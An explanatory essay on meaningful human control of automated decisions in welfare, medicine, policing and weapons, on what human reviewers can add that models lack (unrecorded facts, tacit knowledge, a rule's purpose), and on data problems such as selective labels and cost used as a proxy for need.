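# Meaningful human control and the human knowledge that automated decisions leave out

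## Automated decisions and the people who check them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or gives a score or recommendation that a person uses to decide. Hospitals, welfare offices, courts, employers and armies use such systems, and people who worry about the results tend to ask for a person to check the output. Meaningful human control is a demanding version of this remedy, which requires that people have enough influence over a system, and understand it well enough, for its results to respond to human reasons and for someone to be responsible for them. The remedy assumes, though its supporters do not always say so, that the person who checks can contribute something the software lacks.

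### From the case to the score

In breast screening, radiologists rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how strongly an image suggests cancer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of ratings from an AI system. The briefing also describes software that goes through the documents in a benefit claim and works out whether the claimant is eligible.

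The model is the part of the software that turns information about a case, called the input, into an output, called the score. In one example the input is the image, and in the other it is the declared income and the supporting papers. The score may be a number, a category or a suggested rating. The reviewer is the person who may accept, change or reject the score, and an override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

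Some models are rules that people wrote down. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, counts fixed decision trees as welfare automation alongside chatbots that use large language models. Other models are built from training data, which are past cases with both the inputs and the result on record. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those results. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented hiring system that uses such a model. Applicants record video answers to questions that the employer wrote in advance. The inputs are facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The training data are interviews with current employees, paired with their annual performance evaluations. The model scores each applicant, the employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists who goes through to the next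 round. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. The model can use only what a camera and a microphone pick up, and it learns to predict past evaluations, which may or may not reflect good work.

The number of systems in use is hard to determine. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that a public register listed nine known automated tools in British welfare administration as of September 2025, and that the public had minimal information about six of them.

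### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the output has no effect until that person acts. Examples are a radiologist who must sign off the rating and the pilot of a remotely operated drone. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can complete a whole trip by itself but needs its driver to stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds.

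When humans are out of the loop, nobody reviews an individual case before the system acts. The hiring software rejects applicants this way in the first round. Lethal autonomous weapons are the extreme example. In September 2026 a UN expert group described them as able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the gaps in this wording. People still build the weapon and switch it on, but Anews points out that the person who switches it on may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where.

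These positions describe who must act and when, but reveal little about how much the person contributes. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers stayed in the loop because they made the final decision, yet the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. It treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when the available evidence contradicts it. That may be right, but frequent agreement does not prove it, because officers who judged each case carefully would also often agree with a good tool. One has to look at the cases where the tool was wrong to tell whether officers were deferring to it or agreeing with it.

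### Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute over British weapons policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described an unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a type of target and report to a supervisor, who would authorise the attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group on the law of weapons, contrasted the two statements and argued that a bare promise of human control means little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".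 Operators would need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects of an attack. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that pressing a button on a computer's instruction does not count as meaningful human control.

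States quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons: it left room for some autonomous functions where a ban would not, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the long-running dispute over how to define autonomy. By 2014 it was a central theme of the UN talks, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Its meaning had also begun to grow less clear. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This made it unclear whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each strike, and there is still no agreed definition.

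The 2026 talks dealt partly with how control relates to judgement. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean participant's account, describes how "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement" in the draft, a change the United States supported. Egypt objected that control is meaningful only where there is judgement, and that putting control first would let a state claim to comply by fitting a safety device. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence that obliges humans to exercise judgement however they exercise control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the final text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November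 the member states gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules.

The phrase has spread more easily outside the military. In 2021 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cited work on automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and added hiring to the list. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In 2018 two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and the second, tracing, is that its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understands it. Some writers also credit them with the phrase, but it dates from 2013. In public administration the same concern is often called "human oversight" or "meaningful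 human intervention", and several laws now require some form of review.

### Four things a person might add

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a text on how organisations should arrange human review, describes how an official might once have assessed a family's finances by talking with them in their home. Such a visit could yield several different things, some of which are lost more easily than others when software takes over the assessment.

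The official might learn facts that appear in no file, such as that the heating is off or that a grown-up son has been paying the rent in cash. These facts are unrecorded information, meaning that a person can learn them but they are not among the model's inputs. Undocumented hardship is one example, and the EDPS lists it among the circumstances in which eligibility software should hand the claim to a human.

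An experienced official may also read the same facts better than a novice. She notices that an answer came too fast, or that a tidy folder of bills looks like the work of someone frightened of the post, and she may be unable to say afterwards what tipped her off. Her skilled judgement draws on tacit knowledge, which she cannot fully put into words. Unlike unrecorded information, tacit knowledge can matter even when the reviewer and the model have the same material, as they do with a mammogram.

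An official can also understand the purposes and reasons behind a rule. Suppose that a benefit stops for anyone who spends more than four weeks abroad, so that the state does not go on paying people who have moved away. A claimant who spent five weeks abroad at her mother's deathbed has broken the rule without doing what it is meant to prevent. All the facts may be on file, but the official adds an understanding of what the rule is for. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that public policies are full of ambiguous and conflicting goals, and that discretion lets judges, teachers and social workers take the particular context into account. Article 36 makes a related argument about war. A commander must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and since nobody can state how much harm is excessive,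 applying the rule requires a moral judgement each time.

Finally, the family can speak for themselves. Some of what they say is information the official could write down, but they can also dispute her picture of them, offer a reason she had not considered and expect a reply. The applicants in the hiring scenario also speak at some length, and their words and tone of voice go into the model, but nobody replies to them.

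Collecting more data is, in principle, a good way to deal with unrecorded facts. If a model computes a score f(x) from the inputs x, and officials keep learning some further fact z that matters, the agency can add a field to the form and build a model f(x, z). A model that learns from past cases needs z recorded in enough of them to estimate its weight, and some facts are too rare or too costly to record. These practical obstacles can be very large. Tacit skill is harder to classify, because a model can sometimes learn from examples what an expert cannot explain.

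A rule's purpose is hard to treat as data about a claimant, because it is the same for every claimant. The purpose determines which facts matter and what counts as a right result, and whoever assembled the training data had to settle both before training began. A model trained on past decisions by thoughtful officials may still pick up the purpose, as long as new cases resemble old ones. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory of street-level algorithms, according to which an official can reflect on a novel case and adapt at once, whereas an algorithm gives an illogical answer and improves only after new data arrive. Language models weaken this contrast. They can take the rule, its stated aim and the claimant's letter as text and produce an argument about whether the rule should apply, so software can handle purposes to some extent. But when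 two purposes conflict, somebody has to decide which one prevails, and more facts about the claimant will not settle that.

### What the reviewer also brings, and three questions

Human discretion also has drawbacks. An official who can excuse five weeks abroad can use that freedom to favour people she likes. Two officials can decide the same file differently, and so can one official on different days. Prejudice can feel much like tacit knowledge to the person who holds it. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control for similar reasons. They point out that machines can be faster and more accurate, and are immune to some human weaknesses, such as drunk driving. Combining a person with a machine does not automatically get the best of both. The EDPS cites work by Crootof and others on how it can get the worst, with human bias making the algorithm less consistent and the algorithm's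 speed and rigidity impairing human judgement.

Claims about human review should therefore be separated into three questions: whether the reviewer has something relevant that the model lacks, whether it improves decisions, and whether the oversight process brings it into the decision. These questions are easy to merge. The EDPS, for instance, defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Meaningful oversight then helps by definition, and we still have to find out whether a given reviewer improves decisions.

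The British exam grades of 2020 show how the answers can differ. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The teachers surely knew things about individual pupils that the algorithm left out. Their predictions were not necessarily more accurate, since teachers may be generous, and neither set of grades could be checked against exam results because the exams never took place. An external advisory group provided some oversight, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

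The power to reject a suggestion would not have been enough on its own. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had that power and the skill to use it, but their accuracy still fell significantly when the suggested rating was wrong. Experienced readers were also susceptible.

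## How a person's case becomes a record, and what drops out

An official who visits a family at home can notice that the heating is off, but a model has only the answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, in whatever form the file allows. The people who train the model also choose which result it should predict and whose results it learns from. Each of these steps loses information about the person, and more data would restore only part of it.

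### Questions, answer boxes and later events

Even a very detailed record can miss a lot. The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American families with children born around 2000, collecting answers from parents, teachers and the children. Hundreds of researchers used its data to predict each child's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 variables recorded between birth and age 9. They trained their models on 2,121 children. When tested on other children, the best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average grade for everyone and 1 is perfect.

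Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor. They chose many of the children because the best model had got their grades badly wrong. One was Lola, whose grade average was 3.75 when the model had predicted 3.04. The survey had not measured the network of people who helped her. During a chaotic period in her mother's life, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents lent an address that got her into a better school.

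Hennessey's case was different because the survey included the right question. Asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". That answer didn't record that the two fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from any other child who chose that option. It predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

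Some of the relevant events happened after the record closed, so no survey at age 9 could have included them. Charles attended an online school, and in the one term that counted he worked in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs.

A record can also be wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics. Their errors enter the patient's file as ordinary readings.

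The interviews do not show that a visitor who knew these families would have made better predictions. They took place after the grades were known, and although the interviewer had not been told the grades, the family knew how things had turned out. A neighbour's importance is easier to see once the child has done well. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would have helped much across all the families. A neighbour mattered for Lola, while another child had a landlord who built a gym in the basement. A visitor could have learned some of the important facts, but she would have had to recognise their importance at the time, and she could not have foreseen the gym any better than the model could.

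### A hundred identical records

Suppose a hundred patients have identical records, which don't show whether they have help at home. Fifty have help and a 10% risk of coming to harm, and the other fifty have no help and a 50% risk. Five people in the first group and 25 in the second will come to harm, so a well-trained model gives all hundred a score of 30%. That score is correct as an average, but someone who knew about the help would put each patient's risk at either 10% or 50%.

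Suppose the hospital intervenes whenever the risk is above 25%. The model flags all 100 patients, which catches all 30 harms but leads to 70 needless interventions. A nurse who asks about help at home flags only the 50 patients who have none. She catches 25 harms, misses 5, and makes 25 needless interventions.

| | Harms caught | Harms missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, cut-off 25% | 30 | 0 | 70 |
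| Nurse who knows about the help | 25 | 5 | 25 |

Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a needless intervention counts as 1 and a missed harm counts as r, the model's errors total 70 and the nurse's total 25 + 5r, so the nurse does better when r is below 9. The 25% cut-off implies that r is 3, because intervening is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + r). At that value, the nurse's errors total 40 and the model's total 70.

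Knowing about the help improves decisions only when r is between 1 and 9. If the harm is death and the intervention is a phone call, r may be far above 9, and then it is right to flag everybody. A nurse who understood this would lower her own cut-off and flag everybody too, so knowing about the help would not change her decisions. Nor would it change them if r were below 1, because then even a 50% risk would not justify intervening.

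### Would more questions help?

The obvious remedy is to add a box for help at home. To see how far this remedy reaches, it helps to split a model's error into two parts, as Lundberg and colleagues do. Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. They call it irreducible error, because no method can reduce it without changing the record or the outcome. The second term, learning error, is the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record.

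The irreducible error among the hundred patients is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The new box lowers it to 0.17, the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5. This is a real gain, but most of the uncertainty remains for both the nurse and the model.

Each added question also makes learning harder. If all 12,942 variables in the family study had only two possible values, they would allow 2 to the power 12,942 records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert kept only 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, there would still be 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. Adding questions reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, while adding cases reduces only learning error. The influence of a helpful neighbour or landlord falls between the two kinds of error, because the survey could ask about such people, but there might never be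 enough children with that kind of help to learn from.

Very short records can contain too little information to predict a person's outcome well. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best of several algorithms predicted age at death from core sociodemographic facts with an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results over very short periods, such as a single day, or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one. Their pessimism about prediction therefore applies more to a child's school career than to a patient's next few hours.

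### Predicting cost in place of need

Models often predict a proxy outcome, a measurable event that stands in for what the decision is about. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used product for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

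The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker people do cost more on average. The algorithm was fair by its own standard, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But about $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests that the reasons include barriers such as transport and work, distrust, and doctors' biases. Because of this gap in spending, Black patients at the score that triggered automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

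Predicting a different outcome helped, but more data of the same kind would not have, because a more accurate prediction of cost reproduces the same gap in health. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores. For patients above the 55th percentile, they received further information from the records, and the hospital asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within those bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors knew their patients, and many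 presumably knew that spending differs by race, but little of this knowledge was reflected in who was enrolled.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Later work has looked for ways to catch such a proxy earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that picked out the least biased of three candidate outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients, though somebody still has to propose the candidates. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have passed cost as a reliable measure, because the mistake was to treat cost as need. Discovering that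 mistake requires knowing how patients come to receive care and why some don't.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes, and past decisions often determined which outcomes were recorded. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released him. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model trains on. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies it in models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Doctors decide partly on their own judgement which patients get the test that settles the diagnosis, so the patients who get it are not a random sample.

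Suppose a good doctor asked each of the hundred patients about help at home and rightly kept the fifty without it in hospital. The other fifty went home, and five of them came to harm. The harm that the patients kept in hospital would have suffered at home is missing from the data, so a model trained on those who went home learns that this record carries a 10% risk. If the hospital then trusts the model and sends all hundred home, it should expect 30 harms.

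Data on a million more patients from the same doctor would only confirm the 10%, and retraining can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a minimal case in which a model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them turn out well. The outcomes of rejected people never enter the data, so training on the accepted cases pushes the model's confidence in that feature to the highest value allowed.

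One partial remedy is for a hospital to test some patients whom doctors would normally leave untested. Another is to compare strict and lenient decision-makers, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with judges who act on information missing from the record. In that case, the data narrow the answer only to a range unless researchers make further assumptions. This affects claims that an algorithm would outperform judges, because the released defendants may differ from the detained ones in ways only the judge saw.

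For some patients, the missing outcome can never be recovered. If doctors stop treating someone who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest, nobody will learn whether that patient would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that different ways of filling in such outcomes produced models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but disagreed drastically about the others. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for the uncertain cases, which seems reasonable, although testing a model against those guesses cannot reveal whether the experts were wrong.

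A model's training data can also be out of date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes what Koepke and Robinson called "zombie predictions", which are risk scores that are too high because the training data come from before a reform, such as new support for people awaiting trial. Enough data from after the reform will correct the scores, but until it exists, a judge who knows about the reform has information that the model lacks.

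The judge's advantage is limited, because nobody can see a model's overall accuracy from individual cases. The Epic Sepsis Model warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that, in an outside check of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. We can't tell from these figures whether the model had become outdated, suited other hospitals better or never worked well. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, and routine use had not revealed how badly the model performed.

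### High risk does not mean high benefit

All the calculations above assumed that intervening prevents the harm, but a risk score contains no information about whether it does. If Y(0) is the harm a person suffers when nobody intervenes and Y(1) is the harm when somebody does, then the risk without intervention is E[Y(0) | X] and the benefit of intervening is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Many models estimate neither. Liu and colleagues point out that models commonly learn E[Y | X] from all past cases together, which gives the risk under whatever mixture of help people happened to receive.

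Suppose the intervention for these two groups of patients is an exercise plan that works only with a helper. It cuts the risk from 10% to 2% for patients who have help and does nothing for the rest. If there are 50 places, giving them to the patients at highest risk prevents no harm, while giving them to the others prevents four harms. Now suppose the intervention is a daily visit from a nurse, which cuts the risk from 50% to 10% but adds nothing where a relative is already present. The highest-risk patients are then the right choice, because visiting them prevents 20 harms.

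Real data show similar gaps. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large American trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more lowered cardiovascular risk by 1.65 percentage points, while treating those with a predicted benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. Part of this difference comes from the design, since the second group excludes anyone with no predicted benefit. Another analysis of the same trial found that the treatment's effect among Black participants varied with whether they lived alone. The finding came from a later search through the data, so it needs confirmation, but living alone is the kind of fact a home visitor notices.

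A modelling study of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, illustrates the mechanism. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* (2025) compared Chinese adults aged 40 to 60 who qualified only by their risk with those who qualified only by their expected benefit. The first group had higher blood pressure, and the second had much higher cholesterol, which statins target.

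Even if benefit is the better guide, many agencies use risk, perhaps because benefit is harder to estimate. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by risk usually beats choosing them at random, and that real datasets are often too limited to show who benefits. Estimating benefit requires comparable people who did and did not get the intervention. A randomised trial provides them, but ordinary records do so only if they contain every fact that influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Liu and colleagues note that this condition fails when a judge or care worker relied on something unrecorded, such as a person's demeanour.

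There is also a moral case for helping the worst-off first, even when others would gain more, but data cannot settle how much weight to give it. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), a study of cash transfers in Kenya, concluded that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner cared extremely strongly about redistribution.

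### Richer inputs and what they cost

A model can also work from free text, speech or images, which avoids some of the problems with answer boxes. Hennessey's "not very close" could become a paragraph about what happened at home. A heart trace contains more than a doctor's one-line summary of it, although *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* treats how much the trace reveals about the diagnosis as a separate problem. But notes contain only what someone noticed and chose to write down, and even a complete transcript lacks answers to questions nobody asked. A language model could recover some of these answers by asking follow-up questions, if the person is willing to give them to a machine and something in the conversation suggests the right question.

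More detailed inputs do not reveal outcomes that nobody observed. They do not fix a bad proxy either, since a model given every word of a patient's notes can still be predicting what the patient will cost. The added detail may even make it harder to notice what the score measures.

Fuller records have drawbacks for the people in them. To capture what mattered for Lola, an agency would have had to ask every family who gets the children up in the morning, whose address the school has on file, and whether the mother is involved in anything illegal. Most of the answers would make no difference to any decision. A mother who feared losing her child would have good reason to lie or stay away, so asking more questions could make the record less accurate. Even the harmless-looking box for help at home, if filled in for a whole city, would create a list of frail people who live alone.

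An official can take into account what a person tells her without entering it in a database, which keeps it from the next agency that opens the file. But this makes her decision harder to check, because no one can later review a reason she didn't record. An agency can limit the intrusion by asking a question only when the answer might change what it does. It would not ask the hundred patients about help at home if a missed harm were more than nine times as bad as a needless intervention, because they would all get the intervention whatever they answered.

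## Tacit knowledge and whether models can learn it

An agency can add a box to its form for help at home, but not for what an experienced official notices when a claimant answers too quickly, since she may not know herself what she noticed. People have argued for more than fifty years about whether a machine could acquire a skill like hers. At first they argued about whether experts can explain what they do. A model that learns from examples doesn't need an explanation, so whether it can acquire the skill depends in large part on how much of the skill shows up in the examples.

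### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His opening example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), was that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. The police had a kit of drawings from which a witness could put together a face by choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline. Polanyi pointed out that the kit works only because the witness can match each drawing with the face she remembers, and she can't explain how she does that either. Paying attention to the parts of a skill can even disrupt it, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and falters.

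In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against the artificial intelligence of his time, which consisted largely of programs that applied written rules to symbols. He argued that skilled people rely on their bodies and on long familiarity with a kind of situation, and that rules can't replace this. Someone has to judge whether a rule applies to a case, and if they use a second rule to decide, they have to judge whether that rule applies, and so on without end. One of his examples was chess, where a strong player sees which part of the board matters and considers only a few moves.

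The regress is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write down a complete set of rules for a skill, but a machine could still reach the same result in another way. Chess programs eventually beat the world champion by examining enormous numbers of positions, without anything like a human player's intuitive grasp of the board.

Polanyi's remark also helps to explain which work computers took over first. The economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that a programmer has to understand every step of a task before writing a program to carry it out. Programmers understand the steps of multiplication and bookkeeping, but people organise closets and develop hypotheses without knowing the steps they follow. Autor called this Polanyi's paradox. Computer scientists were trying to get round it by building machines that infer the rules from human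 examples, though Autor then thought the remaining obstacles were immense.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or because it doesn't occur to them that somebody else needs to be told.

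*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins found tacit knowledge among scientists learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. The laser worked only if the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode was short. People who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, and they could do this without understanding why it helped. Later the scientists explained the effect in terms of inductance and wrote it down, which made the knowledge explicit.

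Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks people can in principle make it explicit, and he counts building a machine that performs the same task as one way to do this.

Riding a bicycle through traffic also takes collective tacit knowledge, according to Chicago Reference's description of Collins's book on the subject. This kind of knowledge belongs to a community. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, which presumably depends on the people who buy it. Collins sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

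People usually use all of these kinds of knowledge together. The official who notices a quick answer is using both her ears and her sense of how people in her district talk to officials.

Collins denies that machines know anything, because they don't share our social life. Chuma and colleagues cite an opposing argument by Budding (2025) that language models can have tacit knowledge, meaning internal structure that affects what they do but that they never state. How well the machine performs matters more than this disagreement when deciding whether a reviewer adds anything.

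### Models of a judge's own decisions

Psychologists had found a way to learn from unexplained judgements long before Autor wrote. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He modelled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the test scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions averaged 0.31.

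Robyn Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, similarly modeled a committee that chose graduate students. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students. The model, based on grades, test scores and the quality of the applicant's college, reached 0.25, although the committee had read the whole file. Only admitted students received later ratings, so both figures are subject to the selective labels problem.

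It seems odd that a copy of a judge should beat the judge. To see how it happens, let J be the judge's rating, M the model's prediction of that rating, and e the difference between them, so that J = M + e. Let Y be the true outcome and R the correlation between J and M. Then

r(J, Y) = R · r(M, Y) + √(1 − R²) · r(e, Y).

If e is pure noise, because the judge was tired or had just read a worse file, the correlation between e and the outcome is zero. The judge's accuracy is then R times the model's, and R is less than 1. If R is 0.8 and the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.3, the judge's is 0.24. Fitting a model to many decisions recovers the judge's usual policy and leaves out the day-to-day departures from it.

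But e also contains anything the judge did well that a weighted sum can't express, such as spotting a telling combination of scores or a strange phrase in a letter. With the same numbers, the judge predicts better than the model once e's correlation with the outcome exceeds 0.1. For Goldberg's psychologists and Dawes's committee, the correlation fell below the equivalent threshold in each case. They may still have had tacit skill, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than any such skill raised it.

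It is less clear that the models had learned anything tacit. In *Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974) replaced the fitted weights with random ones, requiring only that each score count in the right direction. On average, these models did about as well as models of the judges. Experts can usually say in which direction a score counts, so the early results are only weak evidence that a model can pick up what experts can't explain, though they are strong evidence for the value of consistency.

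### Copying the best support agents

Language models can pick up patterns much more complex than a weighted sum. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gradually gave them an assistant built on a language model. The developer had trained it on past conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. Nobody had to ask the top performers what they did differently. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

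Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

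This is what one would expect if the model had passed on skill that the best agents couldn't explain. However, the assistant also linked to the company's technical documents, so part of the gain may have come from agents finding written answers faster. The study also had no comparison group that received advice written by the top agents, who might have been able to explain their methods well if asked.

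### A model's guidance against the experts' own

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, made this comparison in mathematics tutoring. They started with 700 conversations between tutors and young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's original reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later. Wang and colleagues had earlier interviewed four expert tutors and turned what they said into a framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

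Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, they also had the model write one set of guidance without any conversations and another from the conversations but with only three steps, like the experts' framework.

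They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and put them in five groups. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared each average with the score of an expert's reply to the same pupil.

| Guidance the novices received | How far they scored below the experts |
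|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.48 |
| Drawn from conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| The experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| Drawn from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight steps scored about as well as the experts, though the margin of error was wide. These novices beat those who had the experts' own framework by a statistically significant 0.52 points.

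Most of this gain was in caring (0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The eight steps for novices began with acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the experts' framework listed encouragement as one of about ten possible strategies. Any teacher could have said "praise the attempt first" if asked for advice in that form, so in Collins's terms this is relational knowledge at most. The format probably mattered too, because when the researchers limited the model's guidance to three steps, it worked no better than the experts' framework.

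About 60% of the replies in the most successful group opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". A grader who sees each reply once may find the phrase caring, but a pupil who gets it after every mistake may no longer see it as a sign that the tutor has noticed anything.

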